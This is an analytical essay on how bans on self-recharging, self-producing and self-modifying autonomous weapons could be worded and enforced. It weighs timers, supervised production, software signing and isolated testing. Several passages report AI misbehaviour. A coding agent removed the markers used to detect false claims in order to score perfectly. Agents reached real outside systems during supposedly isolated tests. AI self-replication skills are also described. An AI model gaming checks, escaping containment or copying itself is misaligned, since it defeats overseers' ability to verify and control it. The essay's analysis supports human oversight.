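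A time limit suits the dock better. An officer would renew the system each day, and if the renewals stopped, the dock would cut the charging current and keep its drones inside. Any drone already in the air would come down within half an hour.

The first two wordings would not cover Poseidon, because it never needs to recharge. The time limit would restrict it, since radio signals penetrate seawater poorly and a daily renewal might not get through. Russia could then use it for a voyage of up to a day, but could not leave it waiting off a coast for months. The limit would barely restrict Burevestnik. At the speed Russia claims, about 930 km/h, that missile could cover 22,000 km in 24 hours, enough to reach any point on Earth.

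Also, neither weapon is probably autonomous in the relevant sense. If people choose the target before launch, the weapon only has to navigate to it. The power ban would then not apply, however it was worded, and nuclear arms talks would be a better place to deal with both weapons.

The best draft would combine the harvesting rule with the time limit. The harvesting rule is simple, and inspectors could often check it by looking for panels or sails. The time limit covers large stores of energy and docks, which the harvesting rule allows. The timer should be a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon's trigger and that the weapon's software can't access. Some landmines already switch themselves off after a set time.

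The time limit has two weaknesses. An enemy who jammed the renewal signal for a day could shut down a whole force, so armies would be tempted to ask for a limit of weeks. A commander could also have a computer send the renewals automatically. The rule would therefore have to require a named person to decide on each renewal, and allow soldiers to renew a weapon by hand when the radio link fails.

### What the ban would cost armies

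Armies want machines that recharge themselves because using people for this work is slow, expensive and dangerous. In its request for drone containers, the Defense Innovation Unit wrote that having one soldier launch, recover and refit each drone "does not scale", according to UAS Vision's *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems*. It also warned that this puts operators at risk, according to TWZ, a defence news site. TWZ also reported on a DARPA notice, which said that groups of drones typically can't operate by themselves for days because they need people to recover, recharge and relaunch them.

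Suppose 500 drones each make 24 half-hour flights a day, and a soldier changes the battery after every flight. At two minutes each, the 12,000 battery changes would take 400 hours of work a day. That is 50 people on eight-hour shifts, all close enough to the front for the enemy to find them. A ban on unattended recharging would require roughly this many people, unless it let one person approve many recharges from a distance. Under the time limit, one officer could renew all 500 drones once a day.

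Much of the military value of endurance comes from surveillance, which the ban would not restrict. Skydweller Aero argues that satellites cannot stay over one place, crewed aircraft cannot stay up long enough, and ships cannot cover enough sea. An unarmed solar aircraft could fill these gaps without breaking the ban. It could also pass a target's position to a weapon that people had recently charged or fuelled. The drawback is a delay, because that weapon may have to travel from a base while the target moves.

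The loss would be larger for armed patrol vessels. Saildrone advertises the armed Surveyor as an "extreme endurance" weapon. A navy that wanted such boats to choose their own targets would have to give up wind and solar power. It could run them on diesel and refuel at sea, or keep wind and solar power by having an operator approve every shot, as the Navy did in its missile test.

The case for the ban is strongest for small drones that wait in ambush. RSI Europe says that operators usually need them to wait for four to eight hours, which an ordinary battery can power. Forbidding solar panels on these drones would therefore barely limit armies, and it would protect the people who use the road after the fighting has moved on. Docks are much more useful to armies, and their drones are less dangerous than solar-powered ones because people can cut off the electricity. It makes sense to forbid harvesting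 outright and allow docks with a daily renewal, even though this leaves more drones able to fly than a strict ban would.

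## What would a ban on unsupervised production forbid?

Cutting a drone force off from chargers achieves little if a command program can keep replacing the drones that run out of power. The production ban would prevent this, but its terms are hard to define. "Production" could mean anything from a machine copying itself to a software download, and "supervision" could mean a careful inspection or one signature a year.

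### Four kinds of production

The ban would forbid a weapon from building copies of itself unless people supervised the work. Self-copying is the most alarming case but also the least likely, and no known weapon can do it.

An automated factory makes weapons but no new factories. The ban would allow such a factory to run with very few staff, as long as they really controlled what it produced.

Field repair restores weapons that people have already approved. Ukraine's defence ministry has authorised mobile workshops called Nebokray to repair and maintain drones, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). A future workshop might run without staff, so drafters need to distinguish repair from production. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, defined a machine's self-repair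 as work that changes neither the number of machines nor their designed mass or complexity. The same test would suit a workshop, because repair that meets it cannot make a force larger than the one people supplied.

However, repair can make a force last longer. Suppose a workshop in the earlier population model returned half of each day's losses to service, cutting the daily loss rate from 5% to 2.5%. About 4,700 of the 10,000 drones would remain after 30 days, compared with 2,150 without repair. An exemption for repair seems reasonable if it excludes fitting new warheads.

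Conversion turns existing civilian machines into weapons, sometimes just by loading software. It needs no factory, so a rule about production lines would not cover it.

### What a machine needs to copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious account of how a machine could copy itself. His machine carries a tape of instructions and moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and either attaches it to the body it is building or throws it back. When the body is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches the new machine on.

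This account leaves out where the parts come from. Von Neumann noted that self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough, and the NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. A ban on machines "building" weapons could likewise fail if people delivered nearly complete drones and a robot fitted the last component. The ban should therefore apply whenever a machine completes a working weapon, however little work remains.

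The NASA team proposed to develop a self-copying factory in four phases:

- A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then assembles another.
- The robot also assembles other useful products.
- People supply only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, so the system must make every part, including the parts of its part-making machines.
- The system starts from ore and soil.

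The team expected working from metal stock to be much harder than assembly, and working from ore to be hardest of all.

Its lunar factory would begin as a 100-tonne "seed" with about 1.7 MW of power and would make its own mass in machinery each year. These were crude estimates, with power alone ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 MW. Doubling once a year means growing by about 0.19% a day, which is too slow to maintain a force that loses 5% of its machines a day. An ordinary factory that buys its parts can replace losses much faster, so it matters more for the ban.

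Freitas and Gilbreath used the word "closure" for a system's ability to meet its own needs, and divided it into matter, energy and information. The table compares their lunar factory with a typical drone plant.

| Need | Lunar factory | Drone plant on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mines and refines lunar soil | Buys plastics, metals and chemicals |
| Parts | Casts and cuts its own | Buys most of them, may print airframes |
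| Chips | Makes them, or imports them from Earth | Buys them |
| Energy | Builds its own solar cells | Buys electricity |
| Assembly | Robots | People, robots or both |
| Instructions | Its own computers, with human override | People decide what to make |

It is difficult for a factory to make all its own parts because each machine it adds to make them has parts too. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *r* new kinds of part in additional machines. Those new kinds require *r* more each, and so on. The total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*), or 2,000 kinds if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA team thought complete closure was possible in principle, but did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses the same standard, requiring the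 factory to make all its components and all the tools for making them.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a system could supply 90–96% of its own needs. People would send the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Making the last few per cent locally would take much more raw material. In all three material mixes that the NASA team analysed, a factory could reach 90% closure, meaning that it supplied 90% of its own needs, by processing 2 to 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kg for the simplest mix, which had 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kg for a mix of 84 elements based on US industry.

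A drone's vitamin parts include its processor, camera sensor, motors, battery cells and explosive. A workshop that prints airframes still depends on people for all of these, so people can easily stop it by withholding them.

The NASA study treated outside control as information that a factory lacks and must get from people, just as it may need to get chips. The production ban would make that dependence permanent. But information is the easiest thing for a factory to get from someone else. Freitas and Gilbreath considered selling "mule" factories, which could not reproduce because they lacked a vital software element or process, and warned that this would invite a black market in "bootstrap kits" that supplied the missing piece. Withholding a physical part that the factory cannot make would be safer than relying on a software lock.

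### Copying software is easier than building hardware

The production ban is adapted from the Beijing red line on replication, which mostly concerns software. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models for some of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of its 20 evaluations, which include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

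The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. UK AISI tests these skills separately, in a sealed environment with simulated services where possible. A model that cannot do the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail in the real world, where it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

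Newer models probably score higher. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported in May 2026 that models had copied themselves along a chain of deliberately vulnerable test machines.

Self-copying software does not bring a self-copying drone much closer. A program can copy itself exactly onto computers that already exist, and a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link. But a machine that builds drones has to find or make every motor, and each one takes material, energy and time.

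The bans don't cover software that copies itself. Suppose a command program copies itself, unchanged, onto a second computer. It hasn't built a machine or changed any code, so it has broken neither the production ban nor the self-modification ban, but switching off the first computer no longer stops it. Drafters could close this gap by forbidding systems that control weapons from copying themselves without human approval.

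### How far production has been automated

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The government plans to make 7 million in 2026. Kyiv Post reported that most independent estimates for that year are five or six million.

Small FPV drones make up most of the total. Ukraine made 3,000–5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million a year. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) summarised an interview in which Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, said he expected output of 8–9 million in 2026.

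Figures for Russia are much less certain. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, Russia planned more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. But TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2–1.8 million drones a year, less than half as many. Both estimates come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

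These totals show that the industry could supply a very large force, but not how much of the assembly is automated. People in Ukraine still decide how many drones to buy and which models to approve. In the first eight months of 2026, the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, about six a day. Pilots also fly most FPV drones, so a larger stock does not necessarily mean a larger autonomous force.

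Robots that build robots are an old idea. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open in November 1980, where industrial robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The company expected the plant to produce about $70 million worth of goods in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, it hoped to produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. A Japanese government study from the 1970s had forecast an even larger reduction, with a crew of ten running a factory that would otherwise need about 750 workers.

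Although those were plans and the FANUC plant was civilian, they still show why a ban should not depend on how many people a factory employs. A hundred supervisors may be enough to control a plant completely, but even a thousand assembly workers don't provide that control if they have no say in the orders a command program issues.

### What supervision must mean

An automated plant running around the clock might make 1,000 drones a day. In early 2026, all of Ukraine's makers of interceptor drones together produced up to that many a day, according to Just Security. A person at the plant could approve each drone, each batch of 100, or a weekly order capped at 7,000. The important number is how many drones the plant can arm before it needs another human decision.

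| What a person approves | Decisions needed | Drones the plant can arm on one approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone | 1,000 a day | 1 |
| A batch of 100 | 10 a day | 100 |
| A weekly order | 1 a week | 7,000 |

Having a person approve each drone would be fairly cheap. At three minutes per drone, a plant making 1,000 drones a day would need six or seven inspectors working eight-hour shifts. A country making 9 million drones a year would need about 155 inspectors on shift each day. But hardly any drones would fail, so inspectors would get used to saying yes. A plant that wanted to save money could also give the whole job to one person, who would have 29 seconds per drone.

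Checking drones in batches lets an inspector test fewer of them, but test each one properly. Suppose an inspector tests ten drones from each batch of 100 before the plant arms the batch. If all 100 have the wrong targeting software, the first test should reveal it. If only five are faulty, the sample will miss all five about 58% of the time. That weakness is acceptable for the ban's purposes, because five faulty drones are a safety problem, while a whole batch with unapproved software could be the start of a runaway force.

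A weekly order takes the least work but carries the most risk. If people lost control just after signing it, the plant could arm another 7,000 drones without breaking its instructions. A yearly order would provide hardly any supervision. Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to procure 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. People chose that quantity, but an automated industry with the same authorisation could run for a year without further approval. UA.News reported a Pentagon order for 1,320 F10 drones from a Ukrainian company. An order of that size is much closer to what the ban needs, because the plant in the example would finish it in about 32 hours.

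The best arrangement is probably for people to order the drones weekly and release each batch before the plant arms it. If people lost control of the plant, it could still build up to 7,000 airframes, but it could arm only the batch already released. Staff could enforce this by locking up the detonators and handing over 100 at a time. As long as the plant cannot make detonators, it could not get more of them by rewriting its software.

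The order should state the model, the quantity and an expiry date, and a named person should sign it. The cap also has to cover everything one command program controls. Otherwise a program with ten plants could arm 70,000 drones a week while each plant stayed within its limit.

### Could a country at war afford it?

Armies will object that they need automation to survive. Ukraine is short of soldiers and is replacing some of them with machines, so a rule that requires more staff would be a real burden. An enemy that ignored the rule might also produce more weapons than an army that followed it.

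But authorising a quantity doesn't have to slow a production line. The example plant takes 2.4 hours to make 100 drones, and staff can test and release one batch while the line makes the next. An officer can sign next week's order before this week's runs out, and a deputy can sign if that officer is killed or out of contact.

Ukraine's experience supports this reply. By October 2026, people at its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point a year earlier, and deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Ukraine also set up an online marketplace where military units choose drones and the state pays. Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, said units got their drones "ten times faster" this way, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able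 to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*. This is a minister's claim about his own programme, and nobody has tested the rule on a fully automated plant. Still, money seems to limit production more than the need for human approval does. A deputy defence minister told NATO legislators that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for it, according to Kyiv Post.

The ban would be a greater burden on a small workshop near the front that was meant to print and arm replacement drones with nobody there. The workshop would need at least one person on site or a reliable link to someone elsewhere. That burden is modest, since the ban is meant to prevent unattended workshops from arming drones.

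### Weapons made from civilian machines

Converting existing drones into weapons is harder to supervise than a factory. Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, warned that people can turn camera drones into autonomous weapons using open-source AI and small onboard processors. He saw no practical way to stop such code from spreading once someone had written it, and no obvious way to prevent people from making small numbers of these weapons at home. His main worry was weapons in large numbers. Companies already fly displays of more than 3,000 small drones, and he expected that special-purpose chips could eventually shrink autonomous weapons to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a shipping container.

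The production ban would apply if a command program sent targeting software to a fleet of delivery drones by itself. It would not apply if a terrorist loaded the software, because a person would have converted the drones. Ordinary criminal law and export controls have to deal with that case. To avoid disputes, the ban's text should state that loading targeting software counts as equipping a machine.

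Because the code would spread, Russell wanted controls on hardware. He proposed that makers of civilian drones check their customers, limit where the drones can fly and build in hardware kill switches. Governments would watch for people who buy parts in bulk or set up assembly lines. These measures would also make it harder for a runaway program to take over civilian drones. If the drones still needed explosives, the program would also need a way to arm them, and at two minutes each, arming 3,000 drones would take 100 hours of work.

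The millions of FPV drones that armies already own are a more pressing problem, because they are designed to carry explosives. If a drone has a suitable processor, new software could be enough to make it choose its own targets. Russell suggested building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the processor and the firing circuit. That would stop software from setting off the charge, but software could still steer a drone that explodes on impact into a target. For those drones, a better safeguard would be a physical switch that someone has to hold down while new software loads. A command program could still send the update to thousands of drones at once, but it could not install it on any of them without a person there to hold the switch.

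## What would a ban on self-modification forbid?

A switch on the airframe can stop a command program from loading new software onto a drone, but the drone might still alter the software it already has. The self-modification ban is meant to prevent this. But every weapon with a computer changes its internal state whenever it runs, so drafters have to decide which changes the ban covers.

### From sensor noise to safety limits

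A drone's behaviour depends on its code, its learned parameters, its stored data and what its sensors detect at that moment. The ban would forbid the drone from changing its code or learned parameters but let the rest vary, so it would allow most small adjustments. For example, a gyroscope's readings drift as it warms up, so flight software keeps updating its estimate of the error and subtracting it, without changing the code that does this.

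Neural networks, the models behind most image recognition, make this harder. Many rescale each image using averages set during training. Engineers can let a network recompute these averages from live video, which can help it work in fog or with a dirty lens. The ban would forbid this, even though it resembles an adjustment to sensor noise, because the averages are learned parameters and changing them can change what the network recognises.

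Storing a map is usually harmless too. A drone that records a new power line and flies around it is applying an approved rule to new data. But if the drone records that it attacked a vehicle beside a certain barn, and from then on treats anything parked there as hostile, it is using its map as a target list. The ban should let a weapon use stored data only for purposes that reviewers have approved, and never to add a new kind of target.

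Switching between approved models carries more risk, for instance when a drone uses one recognition model by day and another at night. People have tested each model, but they also need to test the switching. A drone with four models for each of three functions has 4³ = 64 combinations. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that hidden interactions in complex systems can cause failures that neither designers nor operators anticipated.

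The ban would forbid online learning, because it changes the weapon's learned parameters in the field. It would also forbid a weapon from rewriting its source code, for example by writing itself a new search routine.

The most dangerous changes are to the weapon's goals or safety limits. A drone might enlarge its search area, or lower the confidence required for an attack from 95% to 80%. Under the ban, an operator could still order a larger search area, but the drone could not choose one itself. Changing a goal or limit may mean editing only one number in a settings file, and a lawyer could argue that a setting is neither code nor a learned parameter. The ban should therefore name goals, target lists and safety limits.

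| Change | Example | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to sensor noise | Correcting a gyroscope's drift | Allowed |
| Storing a map | Recording a new power line | Allowed if the data cannot add targets |
| Switching between approved models | Using a night model after sunset | Allowed if people have tested the switching |
| Online learning | Retuning target recognition in flight | Forbidden |
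| Rewriting source code | Writing a new search routine | Forbidden |
| Changing goals or safety limits | Enlarging the search area | Forbidden if the text names limits as well as code |

### Why a ban on changing code is too narrow

A weapon can start attacking something new without any change to its code. As a simplified example, suppose a drone gives each vehicle a heat score and an outline score, both between 0 and 1. It multiplies heat by 0.6 and outline by 0.4, adds the results, and attacks if the total exceeds 0.7. The two multipliers are its learned parameters.

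A tank that scores 0.9 for both heat and outline gets a total of 0.90, so the drone attacks it. A bus with a hot engine scores 0.8 for heat but only 0.3 for outline. Its total is 0.60, so the drone doesn't attack it.

Now suppose tank crews start hiding their vehicles under branches. Outlines become less useful, and online learning shifts the multipliers to 0.9 for heat and 0.1 for outline. The bus now gets 0.75, so the drone attacks it. An uncovered tank still gets 0.90, so a quick check on tanks would show no difference. Real networks have millions of parameters, and nobody can find this kind of mistake by reading them.

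Learning in flight is also less reliable than learning in a laboratory. People there can label the training images as tanks or buses, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. A drone in flight has nobody to label what it sees, so it might have to treat its own confident guesses as correct. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, learning from that guess makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

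Diplomats have also focused on learning. China has listed "evolution" through learning as one characteristic of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. In a 2023 appeal, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross objected to machine learning, which they described as software that "writes itself".

### A test covers only the version tested

Suppose testers run a drone through 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.1%. That result applies only to the version they tested, in conditions like those of the trials. If the drone then retunes itself, it may still be safe, but the trials no longer show that it is.

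Retesting every version soon becomes impossible. If 1,000 drones learn separately and update themselves once a day, they produce 30,000 versions in 30 days. Repeating the 3,000 trials for each would take 90 million trials. If people instead sent the whole force one update a week, they would have about four versions to test, which would take 12,000 trials.

This undermines the weapons review too, because lawyers rely on test results to judge whether a drone can tell soldiers from civilians.

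People can also control a weapon through its design, without relying on an operator, and they lose some of that control if the weapon redesigns itself. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. They found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons concentrated on the design stage. A US delegation had told the expert group that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgment, and that automation can be a way to implement human judgment.

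Tests of an unchanging weapon also go out of date. UNIDIR's examples of causes of failure include changes in the environment after launch and changes in the context for using lethal force. A bus that carried soldiers last week might carry refugees today. A ban on self-modification doesn't solve this problem, though it at least lets people know which version they are testing. Approvals should still expire, and testers should repeat their trials when conditions change.

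Another option would be to test the learning procedure instead of each version. Testers would have to show that the drone stays safe whatever it learns from, including when an enemy chooses some of what it sees. That may be feasible for a narrow adjustment, such as a brightness correction within fixed limits, but it is much less realistic for target recognition.

### The US rule on changed weapons

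The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, already requires new tests when a weapon changes. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original in 2012, annotated the January 2023 version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, the directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" to make sure critical safety features still work. The testers must identify any new operating modes and test the weapon's behaviour in each one. If the rules for moving between modes change, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

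A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that its earlier approval no longer covers it. Three senior officials must approve the changed weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Scharre called this rule "particularly consequential" because it makes clear both that modified weapons need approval and which modifications count.

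The directive does not explicitly ban weapons that modify themselves, and a self-modification ban would settle whether they may keep learning while in use. Under a strict reading of the directive, a drone that learned in flight would need testing after every update, which would make such learning practically impossible. Under a looser reading, officials could approve the learning system once and treat everything it learned as part of the approved design.

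The directive has other gaps. It does not define "substantially". Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing rules, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. The 2023 version weakened the general standard for testing, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended rather than "ensure" it.

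The directive's 2023 wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed annually. An update could easily close the gap by stating whether a change that a weapon makes to itself counts as a change to the system.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

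The best-documented example of self-modification comes from software research. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software, and tasked it with improving its own code.

The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts, it would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. This weakens the case for exempting self-modifying weapons that come with a proof of safety. If researchers can't prove that one change to a coding agent is beneficial, a proof covering every change that a weapon might make in the field seems infeasible.

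The experiment started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. Each round then had four steps:

- The system picked an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
- That agent studied the records of its own test results and proposed an improvement.
- It added the improvement to its own code, which produced a new agent.
- The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

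After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their file-editing tools and learned to attempt a problem several times, then pick the best solution. The gains carried over when the researchers switched to a different language model.

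The system rewrote only the code around its language model and left the model's parameters unchanged, yet its score on SWE-bench more than doubled. A ban limited to learned parameters would allow this kind of change, just as a ban limited to code would allow online learning.

As precautions, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated software environments with strict time limits, let them change only their own code, monitored the changes and kept a record of every version. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But the setup was not a closed environment in the sense of the ban, because the agents used commercial language models through the providers' online services.

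Some of the modifications made the agents worse. New agents that lost the ability to edit code were not developed further. Even among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, those created in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. These setbacks did little damage in a laboratory because the archive still held the earlier versions. When the researchers ran the system without an archive, so that each agent built on the most recent working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. A drone that rewrote its own code in the field would have a similar problem, and a bad version could kill people before anyone noticed.

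The system also improved at what the tests measured, sometimes to the detriment of other abilities. Agents developed mainly on tasks in the programming language Python did slightly better in Python, but worse in other languages, than agents developed on tasks in all the languages. Zhang and colleagues warned that if tests leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify bad behaviour.

A more worrying result came from a side experiment in which the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. According to Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, despite an instruction not to. The equivalent in a weapon would be deleting a safety check to pass a safety test.

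A small drone could not run this process, because one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a lot of computing power. A command program in a data centre is a more realistic candidate. Newer software is making the problem harder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing and archiving agents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* points to later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

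### Software locks and what they miss

Engineers could enforce the ban with four locks, which work best together.

**Read-only memory** holds software that the weapon's processor can read but not overwrite. To install an update, a technician swaps the chip or holds down a physical switch. This prevents the weapon from permanently changing that software, but a computer usually copies a program into working memory before running it, and the program may be able to change that copy. Gödel Agent, another system in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, modifies itself this way while running. Restarting the weapon would remove such a change, but a boat at sea might run for months without a restart.

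**Signed software** carries a digital signature, which the developer creates from a short fingerprint of the software and a secret key. The weapon recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature against it with the matching public key. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The signature must also cover the learned parameters and safety limits, or the weapon could alter them and still pass the check.

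A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether it is safe. If the approved program includes online learning, a valid signature won't stop the drone from learning. Anyone who stole the secret key could sign any software. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the weapon needs a counter that stops it from returning to withdrawn versions.

**Checks at start-up** enforce the signature. A small program in read-only memory checks the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until all the software is running. If a check fails, the weapon stays disarmed. These checks can't detect later changes. One remedy is to repeat the checks whenever an officer renews the weapon's permission to operate, which would be once a day under the time limit proposed for the power ban. The processor can also block changes to the parts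 of working memory that hold code and parameters, although a flaw in the software that controls this protection could undo it.

**Human release** means that no update reaches a weapon until a named person has approved it. The Pentagon has a similar rule for software development. Its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets they used.

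Human review works better for code than for learned parameters. A programmer can read 200 changed lines and find a mistake, but reading 20 million changed parameters reveals almost nothing, so the reviewer has to depend on tests, which may miss something. The computers that build and deliver updates also need protection, because anyone who controls them could change an update after it has been tested. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the Pentagon now requires its departments to treat these automated delivery systems as critical infrastructure.

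Even with all four locks, it makes sense to keep the most important limits out of the main computer. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring self-improving systems with an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. In a drone, the separate timer circuit proposed for the power ban could do part of this job. With its own satellite receiver, the circuit could also disconnect the trigger when the drone left its area. It would not stop the drone from attacking a bus inside that area, and an enemy could give it a false location by faking the satellite signal. None of these locks would let an outsider confirm remotely which software a weapon is running.

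### How closed is a closed environment?

The ban lets people retrain and rewrite weapons in a closed environment, so it depends on that environment staying closed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, both disclosed that their AI agents had acted on other organisations' real systems during tests that were meant to be isolated.

A failure that is rare in any one test becomes likely over many tests. If a laboratory leaves an unintended connection open in 1% of its tests and runs 200 tests a year, it should expect two such failures a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

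The incidents also reveal a weakness in the ban's wording. The ban lets changes leave a closed environment only after human approval. That covers sending an updated model to a drone, but an agent that reaches outside systems during a test can do harm without sending out any update. The definition should therefore also cover actions and messages.

Weapons should be physically isolated wherever possible. A computer with no radio and no network cable is safer than one with a setting that blocks outside traffic, because people get settings wrong. Test drones should carry dummy charges, and nothing in the laboratory should be able to send commands to live weapons. Someone outside the development team should check the isolation before each series of tests. If a leak occurs, the army should go back to the last version that people approved before the leak.

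Physical isolation is inconvenient because testers have to carry data in and updates out, perhaps on a storage drive. It would also exclude setups like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which depended on online services, so a military laboratory would have to run its own models. That is expensive for large AI systems, but a drone's recognition model is small enough to retrain on a modest set of computers.

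Even a sealed laboratory can produce a dangerous update, because the training data comes from outside. An enemy who knows that an army retrains its drones on battlefield footage can try to influence what they learn. For example, he could disguise tanks as buses, hoping the next version will attack real buses, and then blame the army for the deaths. People should check the labels on new footage and always test the new model on civilian vehicles it did not see in training.

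### Adapting to jamming

The best military argument against the ban is that a weapon that cannot adapt quickly may soon become useless. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that drones use for control and navigation. Drone makers respond by changing frequencies, using fibre-optic cables instead of radio, or adding software that guides the drone to its target after it loses contact with the pilot. The other side then adapts to those changes.

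Much of this adaptation needs no self-modification. A drone can hop between approved frequencies, or switch to an approved camera-based navigation model when it loses its satellite signal. If a drone explodes on its target, anything it learns is useful only during the few minutes of its attack, unless it sends the lesson to other drones. A base can learn and share such lessons better, because it can combine footage from the whole force.

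The compromise is to retrain at the base on recordings from the whole force, and have a named person release each tested update. Directive 3000.09 already moves toward this by requiring testers to confirm that people can reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

How much a ban would weaken an army depends on how long updates take. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day and 60 hit their targets, until new jamming cuts this to 20. Drones that adapt by themselves recover after one day, while drones updated from the base recover after five. If the enemy changes its jamming once a month, the self-adapting drones score 1,760 hits in 30 days and the others score 1,600, or 9% fewer. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for knowing what the weapons will attack. If each update took 15 days, the drones updated from the base would score only 1,200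 hits, 32% fewer, and commanders would be tempted to ignore the ban.

Fast approval is therefore essential, and the Pentagon is trying to speed it up for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 28 September 2026. The memo calls for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also stops the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days, though fast for a legal review, is still a long wait for a frequency change, so armies would need to reserve full reviews for changes that affect targeting or safety limits and use a shorter test for minor radio updates.

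The Pentagon's broader plans do not depend on drones that rewrite themselves either. Two officials leading a new programme for autonomous warfare wrote in October 2026 that their goal was "a system built to adapt at scale" rather than any particular drone, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. In that system, the military uses competitions, exercises and combat results to decide which weapons to buy more of. It can adapt this way while each weapon stays the same between updates.

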